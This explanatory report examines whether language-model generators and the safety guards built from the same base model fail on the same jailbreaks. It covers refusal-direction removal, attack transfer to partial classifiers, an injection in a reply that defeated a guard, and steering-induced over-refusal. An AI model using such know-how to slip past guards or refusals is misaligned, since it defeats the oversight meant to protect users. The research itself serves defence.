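# Do AI models and their guards fall to the same attacks when they share a base model?

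## Generators, guards and the base models they share

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. Companies that put one into a product usually add components that screen user input, screen the model's output, or score its drafts. Many of these components are also language models, and many began as copies of the network they check.

This arrangement is appealing because a harmful answer reaches the user only if every component fails at once. It gives less protection if the components fail on the same inputs. If a message manipulates the main model into giving help it should refuse, a guard built on the same base model may share the weakness, or its different training may have removed it. Similarly, when a group of AI agents all run one model and read each other's messages, an input that works on one agent may work on all of them.

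In this report, a base model is a trained network that developers use to make other models by further training or prompting. Developers usually create a base model by pre-training a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the same internal numbers (the weights, or parameters) for a particular job. Instruction tuning is a common kind of fine-tuning that turns the pre-trained network into an assistant that follows requests and refuses some of them.

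### One request through the pipeline

A user might ask a company's assistant for a working phishing email and wrap the request in text meant to get past the assistant's refusals. The message first goes to an input guard. Guards are models or classifiers that judge inputs or outputs and can block them. At this stage the guard has only the user's side of the conversation and a policy listing the forbidden kinds of content. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which documents its guard Llama Guard 4, instructs developers to leave out the assistant's reply when they check an input. The guard then returns "safe", or "unsafe" and a second line listing the categories violated.

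If the message passes, it goes to the generator, the model that writes the answer or takes the action. The generator typically reads the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any web pages, files or tool results the application has fetched, which is more than any other component reads. It has to work out what the user wants and decide whether to help. Developers train generators to refuse harmful requests, so the generator is also a line of defence.

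An output guard then reads the reply together with the user's message, which Meta treats as important context for the verdict. The attacker's wording can therefore also mislead the output guard, but this guard has a narrower task. It only has to recognise harmful content in the reply, such as a phishing email, even if it misses the trick that produced it. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, built this difference into its guard Qwen3Guard, which applies its label for manipulation attempts only to inputs and labels replies by the harm they contain. One variant, Qwen3Guard-Stream, judges the reply token by token as the generator writes it, so the operator can stop it partway.

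Some systems add a critic, a model that scores or reviews another model's work without necessarily blocking it. A critic reads the task and the draft, and often the draft's sources. Guards and critics overlap. IBM says its Granite Guardian models judge whether prompts and replies are harmful, but also whether the retrieved documents support a reply and whether a proposed tool call is valid. In this report, "safeguard" means any protective component, including fixed rules that involve no model.

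The guard's placement matters in practice. According to *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta's published description of the model, an input check stops unsafe requests before they reach the generator, while an output check gives the generator a chance to answer them safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced safety violations more than output checks did, but also raised the refusal rate more. Some of the extra refusals may be false refusals, in which harmless requests are blocked. Every guard involves a trade-off between false refusals and missed harm. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of unsafe replies and 11% of safe ones, averaged over the harm categories.

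Real pipelines can be more complex than this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content in domains such as biology and self-harm, then passing it to a slower model, Safety Reasoner, which works through a written policy before giving a verdict. In some launches, this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of total compute.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and transfer

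A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The phishing request above is an attempted jailbreak. A web page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail would be an injection, and the user might be its victim. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, draw roughly this distinction but let the categories overlap, since an attacker can use an injection to cause a jailbreak, as well as to steal data or misuse tools. They use "indirect prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive in outside material such as documents and emails.

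Neither term fits a guard perfectly, because a guard fails by giving a wrong verdict, not by giving help it should have refused. But a guard that is a language model reads the attacker's text just as the generator does, and that text can contain instructions. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 may itself be open to adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and IBM warns similarly about adversarial attacks on Granite Guardian.

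Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful result. The rate means little unless we know what each attempt targeted. An attack on the generator alone succeeds when the generator complies, but an attack on the whole pipeline must also get the harmful reply past the guards. The grader that decides whether a reply was harmful is often another language model, and it makes errors too.

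An attack transfers when an input made against one model also works on another. For example, an attacker might develop an input on a model whose weights anyone can download and then try it on a commercial system. Transfer between generators is the familiar case, but an input can also transfer from a generator to its guard. Evidence for one kind of transfer is not enough to establish the other, because generators and guards have different jobs. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the input to it, so they do not have to rely on an existing input happening to transfer. A defence that does well against a fixed list of old attacks may therefore fail against an adaptive attacker.

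### Four degrees of sharing

"The guard shares the generator's base model" can describe several quite different arrangements.

In the closest arrangement, the guard is the generator with a different prompt. The operator runs the same weights a second time and asks for a safety verdict instead of an answer. This requires no training, but it tends to produce a mediocre classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the company gave its open gpt-oss models several content policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 32.5%.

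More often, the developer fine-tunes the guard from the generator's base, so the two networks start with the same weights and diverge during training. On the test just described, the fine-tuned guard gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, and the smaller pair showed a similar gain, from 32.1% to 43.6%. These scores measure accuracy, not resistance to manipulation. OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could make each model write a phrase that the system prompt forbade. The larger model passed 78.0% of the time before guard training and 72.8% after, and the smaller one fell from 63.9% to 51.2%. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, which is not how an operator would use a guard, so the results are weak evidence about guarding. But they suggest that training a model to classify harm does not necessarily make it harder to hijack.

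Fine-tuned guards vary a good deal in how much they inherit from their base models. Qwen built the generative version of Qwen3Guard from the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, so it inherits their training in following instructions as well as the pre-trained network. Meta built Llama Guard 4 from the pre-trained Llama 4 Scout but discarded much of the network. Scout has layers that combine one shared block with sixteen specialised ones, and Meta kept only the shared block before training the result to classify. Meta acknowledges that the guard still inherits something, listing the pre-training data among the factors that may limit its judgement.

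A guard and a generator are less closely related when they are built from different models by the same developer. For example, Meta also offers Llama Guard 4 for use with the older Llama 3 generators. The weights differ, but the developer may have reused training text, annotators and safety policies.

Unlike a guard that reads text, a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers that encode the model's input at each layer. A probe on the generator depends on the generator's encoding of the message, so an input that distorts this encoding may also disable the probe. However, the encoding can contain evidence of harm that the generator does not act on. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that production systems sometimes include a probe and that other safeguards depend on the generator's network in less visible ways.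 For instance, one common filter blocks messages that the generator's network scores as improbable text.

A probe shares almost all of the generator's computation but may still catch what a separate guard misses, so we can't rank these arrangements by danger from how much they share. A generator and its guard can also be linked through training data. Qwen labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data by a vote among Qwen models, and later corrected the labels by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The team also tried using the finished guard as a source of feedback for training a generator. A mistake in the labels could therefore reach both the guard and the generator, whatever weights they started from.

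### Which guards share which bases

The developers of the main open guards state which base model they started from. The table draws on the pages already named, plus Google's *ShieldGemma* and *ShieldGemma model card*, which cover its two generations of guard, and IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Guard | Developer | Network it starts from | What it judges |
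|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, pre-trained and then pruned | Prompts and replies, including images |
| ShieldGemma 1 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Google | Gemma 2 | Prompts and replies |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | Google | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | Images only |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Qwen | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Prompts and replies |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (8B) | IBM | Granite 4.1 8B | Prompts, replies, use of sources, tool calls |
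| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B, 120B) | OpenAI | gpt-oss of the same size | Any text, under a policy the operator writes |

Every developer here built its guard from its own family of models, so an operator who gets both generator and guard from one developer will tend to end up with related models without deliberately choosing them. Anyone can download these guards, though, so an operator could instead run a Qwen guard with a Llama generator.

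### The arithmetic of joint failure

Joint failure is the event that two components both fail on the same input. Let p₁ be the share of inputs on which one component fails and p₂ the share on which the other does. If the failures were independent, the joint rate would be p₁ times p₂. In general it is

P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. The formula is just the definition of correlation rearranged. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The covariance of the two scores is then the joint failure rate minus p₁·p₂, the standard deviation of each score is √(p(1 − p)), and ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations.

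If the generator complies with 300 of 1,000 attempted jailbreaks (p₁ = 0.30) and the guard would miss 100 of the same 1,000 (p₂ = 0.10), then √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) is about 0.137.

With ρ = 0, both fail on 30 of 1,000 attempts (3.0%). With ρ = 0.25, a seemingly mild correlation, both fail on about 64 (6.4%), which more than doubles the attacker's success rate even though neither component has become worse. The maximum is 100 attempts (10%), because the two cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, and they reach it at a ρ of about 0.51.

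Even there the guard is worth having, since it cuts successful attacks from 300 to 100. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that correlation reduces what a second safeguard adds, but the second safeguard still helps as long as it blocks anything that the first one admits. At the ceiling, however, the generator's refusals add nothing to what the guard blocks, because the generator complies with every attempt that the guard misses.

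The ceiling also makes raw correlations hard to compare. For this pair, a ρ of 0.45 is close to the maximum, whereas two components with equal failure rates could in principle reach 1. The formula also assumes that both components evaluate the same input in parallel. Real pipelines run in sequence, as Alotaibi and Ahmed observe, and a component that rewrites the prompt changes the next one's input. An output guard evaluates a reply that the generator must write first.

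A more basic difficulty is that ρ can have more than one cause. Some harmful requests get past any safeguard more easily than others, and this alone will correlate the failures of two components that have nothing else in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared seven safeguards by the harmful requests that got past each, and could not distinguish any pair's correlation from that between two runs of one attack on an unguarded model. A positive ρ between a generator and its guard is therefore not by itself evidence that their shared base model makes them fail together.

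### Four views of the common base

Researchers and engineers disagree about what drives ρ and what to do about it. Some think that components with the same base model share its weaknesses, because fine-tuning leaves most of what the network learned in place. If so, ρ should rise with the degree of sharing. Others give more weight to the guard's training. They argue that classifying attacks is a different task from answering questions, and that a well-trained guard built on the generator's base model can be better than a badly trained guard built on a different one.

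Others suspect that the choice of family matters little because all model families are converging on the same weaknesses, through similar data and methods and training on each other's outputs. If they are right, a guard from a rival developer is less independent than its label suggests. Another view is that safeguards should be heterogeneous, with different base models, data or methods, so that no single input defeats them all.

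The recommendation makes most sense if weaknesses inherited from the base model are real and differ between model families. If training matters more than the base, an operator could get much the same benefit by keeping the guard's base and changing its training data. If the families have become alike, the useful variety has to come from methods that don't rely on another language model to judge the text. The disagreements are about whether a weakness in the base survives fine-tuning, whether attacks transfer more readily between related models than between unrelated ones, and whether any reduction in joint failures is worth a weaker guard or more false refusals.

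## The view that components with one base model share its weaknesses

The clearest statements of this view come from researchers who study systems of many AI agents, because the agents in such a system often all run on one base model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, because only well-funded developers can afford to train a leading one. They acknowledge that some newer developers have done so more cheaply. But if this concentration continues, they expect "correlated risks of shared failure modes", along with shared security vulnerabilities and biases. They add that failures among agents with the same training might not be independent, which testing one agent in isolation can miss.

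Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call the same danger "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute for organisations that control all the agents in a system. They warn that when the agents share a model, "a single adversarial prompt, edge case, or novel scenario can trigger all agents simultaneously". An operator may then mistake the agents' agreement for reliability. Reid and colleagues consider the risk highest when every agent runs the same base model, which they describe as the status quo because differentiating the agents takes resources and means giving up the convenience of a standard model.

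Their example is an imaginary fraud-detection system with five agents. The agents have different jobs, such as scoring risk or checking compliance, but all are fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a scheme whose wording the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents approve it with high confidence, and the fraud continues until human auditors notice. A generator and its guard are in much the same position when they share a base model, though their jobs and fine-tuning differ.

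Reid and colleagues distinguish a shared blind spot from conformity, in which agents talk each other into an error. A shared blind spot would appear even if the agents never exchanged a message, so an operator can look for it by giving each agent the same cases separately. It would be worrying if the agents sometimes disagreed on known types of fraud but were all confidently wrong about new ones. That pattern wouldn't establish that the shared base model was the cause, since a new scheme may be hard for any model. Both groups argue mainly from how developers build models, not from counts of joint failures, so their argument depends heavily on whether the underlying mechanism is real.

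### From shared weights to a shared failure

How a language model handles a message depends on its activations, which pre-training largely shapes. A generator and a guard built from the same base model therefore start out encoding a message in the same way.

Suppose the generator refuses a request for a phishing email because some feature in its encoding of the request is strong. A jailbreak that weakens this feature will stop the refusal. If the guard's verdict depends on the same feature, and guard training has left it in place, the same text should also weaken it in the guard. The guard will then return "safe", even though nobody designed the text to fool it.

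This argument could fail if refusal does not depend on a compact feature, if jailbreaks do not affect that feature, if guard training moves it, or if the guard relies on a different one. Researchers have examined these possibilities separately, and mostly in generators.

### How to find a refusal direction

The best-known evidence for a compact feature comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at every layer, at the tokens that the chat format places after the user's instruction. For each layer and token position, they computed

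r = μ − ν

where μ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and ν is the mean on the harmless ones. The result, r, points from the model's typical encoding of a harmless instruction towards its typical encoding of a harmful one. This gave them many candidates per model. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least.

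They then intervened on the model as it ran. If x is an activation and r̂ is r scaled to length one, removing the direction means replacing x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

and adding it means replacing x with x + r. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Removing the direction from an activation of (2.5, 4) leaves (0, 4), while adding r gives (4.5, 4). The second number stays the same in both cases.

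Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories. So refusal in these models seems to depend on something fairly compact, which an intervention can disable without damaging much else.

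The effect also depended on the system prompt. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of a standard test set under its default system prompt, and to 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B the prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without). So when operators use the generator itself as a guard, with a different prompt, the two copies of the same weights can respond quite differently to the same interference, at least in some models.

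Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction. They used one manipulative string that worked on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in their set. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions on their own, with this string, and with a random string of the same length. They then measured the cosine similarity between the model's final activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for the instructions on their own and with the random string, but the manipulative string lowered it to roughly the level of harmless instructions. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added text.

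A related guard could plausibly share this kind of failure, but the evidence comes from one string and one small model. Arditi and colleagues claim to show that such a direction exists, not to explain refusal fully. They also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent something like harm or danger. The difference matters for a guard because its job is to recognise harm, which it could still do after losing whatever makes a chat model decline.

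### One direction or many

The basic finding also holds in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, except that it compares prompts the model refused with those it did not. Adding and removing the resulting direction had the intended effects.

The claim that only one direction controls refusal has held up less well. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. These families form cones in activation space, and some of the distinct mechanisms are visible only when researchers account for non-linear effects.

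*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) separates 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of requests that are vague or beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share, with other features shaping the style of each kind.

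A common core of refusal supports the view that related components fail together, because one input could weaken most kinds of refusal at once. But if there are also separate refusal mechanisms, an input might disable one in the generator while another still works in a related model. The removal experiments in the same paper suggest that such mechanisms exist, since some components of refusal remained after a direction was removed.

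### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A feature of the base model can cause joint failures only if it survives the training that turns the base into a guard. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer some evidence that such features are durable. They fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models began to comply with harmful instructions they had not seen in training, but their internal encoding of those instructions as harmful barely changed. The result was similar for the encoding of refusal.

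Arditi and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results, in which fine-tuning left the relevant internal mechanisms largely intact. In one, Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then found they could undo the change by rescaling a small number of weights.

However, training on a few hundred examples of bad behaviour is mild compared with guard training. Guard training usually changes the task from writing an answer to giving a verdict, and Llama Guard 4's developers also removed much of the network beforehand. None of these experiments compares a generator's refusal direction with the corresponding direction in a guard made from the same base. They make it plausible that a weakness persists through fine-tuning, and a more direct test is to take attacks on a released model and try them on its fine-tuned versions.

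### A safety classifier cut out of a model

Further evidence comes from two networks that share some weights but produce different outputs. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) started from the idea that safety training creates a classifier inside a chat model, which sorts requests into those to refuse and those to answer. To approximate it, they kept only a model's early layers and trained a linear classifier on the activations of the last layer kept to predict whether the whole model would refuse. They did this for versions of Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Granite, all with fewer than 9 billion parameters. With only a fifth of a model's layers, the best classifiers predicted the whole model's refusals with F1 scores (a measure that counts both missed refusals and false alarms) above 80%.

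They then tested whether attacks transferred between the whole models and the partial classifiers. Inputs that fooled a whole model usually fooled its partial classifiers too, as long as these kept at least half the layers. The transfer rate settled above 70% in most settings and exceeded 95% for Llama 2. In the other direction, 70% of the inputs produced by attacking a classifier made from half of Llama 2 also defeated the whole model, while attacking the whole model directly succeeded 22% of the time.

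Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the jump from 22% to 70% to the attacks' different objectives, so it does not measure how much the part and the whole have in common. The direct attack tried to make the model begin its response with particular words, while the attack on the classifier needed only a misclassification of any kind, which is easier to find. Llama 2 was also unusually resistant to the direct attack. On the same data, direct attacks on the other three models succeeded between 62% and 94% of the time, leaving much less room for improvement.

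The transfer is more informative than the gap because it shows that an input found using one output can defeat a different output that depends on the same layers. But the partial classifier resembles the whole model much more closely than an ordinary guard does. Its layers are exact copies, and its training labels are the model's own decisions, including the mistaken ones. A guard has altered weights and is trained on labels for whether content is harmful, rather than whether a particular generator would refuse it. The study is therefore close to a best case for transfer, and its design better matches a probe on the generator than a separate guard.

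### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The 2025 finding of "subliminal learning" by Cloud and colleagues suggests that models with the same starting weights share more than their visible behaviour shows. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers prompt a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it generate unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences. They then fine-tune a student model on this data, which never mentions the trait. The student sometimes acquires the trait anyway, naming cats as its favourite animal or even answering in cat puns.

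Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. They reported that traits pass mainly between models that began with the same weights. On their account, the numbers carry traces of the teacher that have little effect on most networks but push a closely related one toward the teacher's traits. Supporters of the shared-weakness view can reasonably take this as a sign that shared starting weights have effects that nobody can see by reading the data.

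Subliminal learning provides little evidence about jailbreaks, though. It changes the student's weights through training, whereas a jailbreak acts on a finished model through a single input. A preference for cats is also not a vulnerability, and two models sharing it does not show that the same text would manipulate both. The scope of the effect is also in doubt. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers have had to investigate the effect in open models.

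The finding is more relevant to how developers train guards. Qwen used one of its own models as a teacher when correcting the labels for Qwen3Guard. If traits can pass through data between models that share a base model, a guard might in principle pick up its teacher's traits along with the labels. But a label of "safe" or "unsafe" can carry much less hidden information than a long sequence of numbers, so this remains a conjecture.

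### Recognising harm after refusal has gone

The most serious challenge to the mechanism concerns the feature that a guard relies on. Zhao and colleagues asked whether chat models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Much of the tendency to refuse appears only at the later token. When they left out the formatting tokens, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

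They then looked at the model's mistakes, since a model that behaves properly usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, which makes harm and refusal hard to separate. At the end of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier activations seem to track whether a request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model will refuse it.

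The researchers used the same difference of means as Arditi and colleagues to compute a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to harmless requests could produce refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction had changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction had mainly made it more likely to decline.

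Many of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested lowered the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. In some cases, persuasive rewording also made the model internally represent the request as harmless. This suggests a more specific version of the shared-weakness view. A guard with the generator's base model should still catch many jailbreaks that only suppress refusal, because the evidence of harm is still there. It should be more likely to fail along with the generator when the input disguises the harm.

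Zhao and colleagues tested part of this idea with a safeguard they call Latent Guard, which flags a request when the generator's own activations at the earlier point look more like those of harmful requests than of harmless ones. Among persuasive jailbreaks that had already defeated Qwen2, Latent Guard flagged 75.0% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. On ready-made jailbreak templates, Llama Guard 3 did better, flagging 91.4% to Latent Guard's 53.5%. Since Latent Guard is not a separate model, these results show that the generator's network often retains usable evidence of harm after it has been jailbroken, but not that a guard fine-tuned from the same base would use that evidence.

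The results for Llama Guard 3 give limited evidence on whether a separate guard shares its generator's weaknesses. It caught 99.2% of the optimised strings that had defeated Llama 3, a generator from its own family, so belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee a joint failure. It caught only 6.8% of the persuasive jailbreaks that had defeated Llama 3, but it also did badly on those that had defeated Qwen2, which is from another family. The guard therefore seems to struggle with this kind of attack in general, rather than to have inherited a weakness. Only the templates fit the shared-weakness view well, as Llama Guard 3 caught 50.0% of those that had defeated Llama 3 and 91.4% of those that had defeated Qwen2. However, the two sets contain different prompts, because each includes only the ones that defeated that generator.

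### Different jailbreaks use different features

The simple mechanism also depends on jailbreaks succeeding in broadly the same way. In 2024, Kirch, Field and Casper tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma 7B from 35 methods. They trained probes to predict from the activations at one layer whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included examples of every method, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a small non-linear one 87%. Then, for each of the nine methods that succeeded in more than 10% of attempts, they trained the probes without that method and tested them on it. Average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the non-linear one, where guessing would give 50%. On some methods the probes did worse than guessing.

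If all jailbreaks worked by suppressing one feature, a probe trained to detect it in eight methods should also have detected it in the ninth. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features, many of them non-linear. To test this, they shifted the model's activations according to what each probe had learned. The non-linear probe raised the success rate of harmful requests from 17% to 74%, while the linear one raised it only to 26%, even though the linear probe was the better predictor. These results come from one model and a layer that the researchers chose arbitrarily, so other layers might contain a more general signal.

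These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that every jailbreak exploits the same weak point. They are compatible with a narrower claim, that a given jailbreak exploits the same feature in two models with the same base. If so, a generator and its guard could both be vulnerable to one attack but differ on another, and the correlation between their failures would depend on which attacks the tester included.

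## The view that a guard's training matters more than its base model

A guard and a generator built on the same base model have different jobs. The generator has to help with almost all requests and refuse the rest, so an attacker can try to make these aims conflict. The guard only has to recognise certain content and doesn't need to do anything else well, so its developers can train it on large numbers of disguised attacks, each labelled with the right verdict.

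People who hold this view can accept that the guard starts out encoding messages the same way the generator does, but they expect training to change how the guard uses that encoding. Zhao and colleagues' results make this plausible, because a jailbroken network often still held evidence of harm that a guard could learn to use.

The limit on joint failures also gives the view some support, because they can't be more frequent than the guard's own misses. A guard that misses 2% of attacks keeps joint failures at or below 2%, however closely it is related to the generator. Suppose the generator complies with 30% of attacks and an unrelated guard misses 20%. Even if their failures were independent, both would fail on 6%. In this invented example, the well-trained guard is the better choice even if it shares the generator's base model. But a guard's miss rate depends on the attacks, and an adaptive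 attacker who targets the guard can raise it.

A clean test of this view would compare guards trained differently on the same base model, and also guards trained the same way on different base models. Researchers have done a fair amount of the first comparison and very little of the second.

### Guards made by prompting alone

An early study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, December 2024), shows both the promise of this view and its limits. The researchers tried to stop language models from helping with a single forbidden task, making a lethal bomb. They reasoned that one narrow task should be easier to defend against than a long list of harms. They counted a reply as harmful only if it added specific, usable detail that the user had not supplied. They judged the replies themselves because an automated grader, if also used as the guard, could get a perfect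 score just by agreeing with itself.

The researchers compared their own guard, CoT-4o, with two settings of Meta's Llama Guard 2 and three guards from HarmBench, a public set of jailbreak tests. Of the HarmBench guards, one was fine-tuned from Llama 2, one was fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, and one was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt asking for a verdict. CoT-4o also ran on GPT-4o without further training. It read the user's request and the reply, then worked through a checklist. A fixed program checked its reasoning and blocked the reply if the guard flagged any item or its reasoning didn't follow the expected format.

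The researchers considered a guard broken if it would have to refuse more than 5% of ordinary requests to catch every successful jailbreak.

One small test shows that a model and a guard with identical weights don't have to fail together. GPT-4o, acting as a generator, gave dangerous help on all ten tries at one hand-written request. The HarmBench guard made from GPT-4o caught all the explicit replies to requests of this kind, while refusing only 0.24% of ordinary requests. However, the guard had the easier task, since it was reading a finished reply.

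Wang and colleagues credit that guard's success to its more powerful base model, which counts against the view that training matters most. The guard used a prompt and beat weaker models that had specialised training. On the same requests, the guard fine-tuned from Llama 2 would have had to refuse 6% of ordinary requests, and the one fine-tuned from Mistral 96%.

The ranking changed under a prompt injection that reached the guard through the generator's reply. The HarmBench guard on GPT-4o failed completely, with a score of 100%, while CoT-4o scored 0.12%. Both used GPT-4o, so the difference came from the prompt, the formatting of the transcript and the program that checked the verdict.

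CoT-4o did better than the other guards in most tests, but one of 321 existing jailbreaks got past it every time, while every other guard caught all 321. Since CoT-4o had no threshold to adjust, the only way to stop that jailbreak was to refuse everything. In a public trial, people found six workable attacks in over 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these to improve the prompt. The comparison somewhat favours CoT-4o, because one of the automated attacks searched for cases where it raised an alarm and a rival did not. The researchers blame the remaining failure on writing prompts by hand and suggest that fine-tuning would help.

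### From written rules to a trained guard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used fine-tuning on a much larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Several of the researchers had also worked on the bomb-making study. The team focused on stopping universal jailbreaks, reasoning that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers at many steps of a technical process.

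The method begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the guards should block and allow. One rule might forbid advice on producing restricted chemicals, and another might allow school chemistry. Including training data generated from the list of harmless topics raised robustness by over 40%, probably because it helped the guards tell dangerous requests from those that merely resemble them.

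A "helpful-only" model, trained to assist but not to refuse, then wrote requests covering the rules, and harmful and harmless replies to them. The researchers removed any accidental refusals from the data. They then translated the examples, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the guards learned from examples in which the harm was already disguised. These changes preserved each example's meaning and therefore its label. For some versions, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks.

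The input guard reads the user's side of the conversation and gives its verdict by predicting the next words. The output guard reads only the reply, so the attacker's message can affect it only through what the generator writes. But the output guard may miss a harmful reply written in code, because it doesn't see the message that set up the code. The researchers trained the input guard to block attempts to set up such codes, so each guard can catch some attacks that the other misses.

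The output guard also has to work while the generator is still writing. After each token t, it produces a raw score z_t, which the function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. In training, the guard's estimate that the complete reply will be harmful is

p_t = (1 − ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t))

The weight ω starts at 0, so each token's score counts separately, and rises steadily until it reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. From then on, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the guard works in use, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. If the scores for four tokens were 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, the running maximum would be 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.60, the system would stop at the third token, and the later drop would make no difference.

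To train the guard, the researchers minimised

L = λ·L_text + Σ_t B(y, p_t)

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and B is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. Every beginning of a harmful reply has the label "harmful", even if its first words are innocent, so the guard learns to anticipate where a reply is going. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much it counts. Including it keeps the guard from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling.

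### What Anthropic disclosed about the base models

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the prototype guards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If models with a shared base also share weaknesses, those weaknesses should be a concern in a setup like this. For later automated tests, they built the guards from a version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pre-trained, and used them to protect a newer release of Sonnet.

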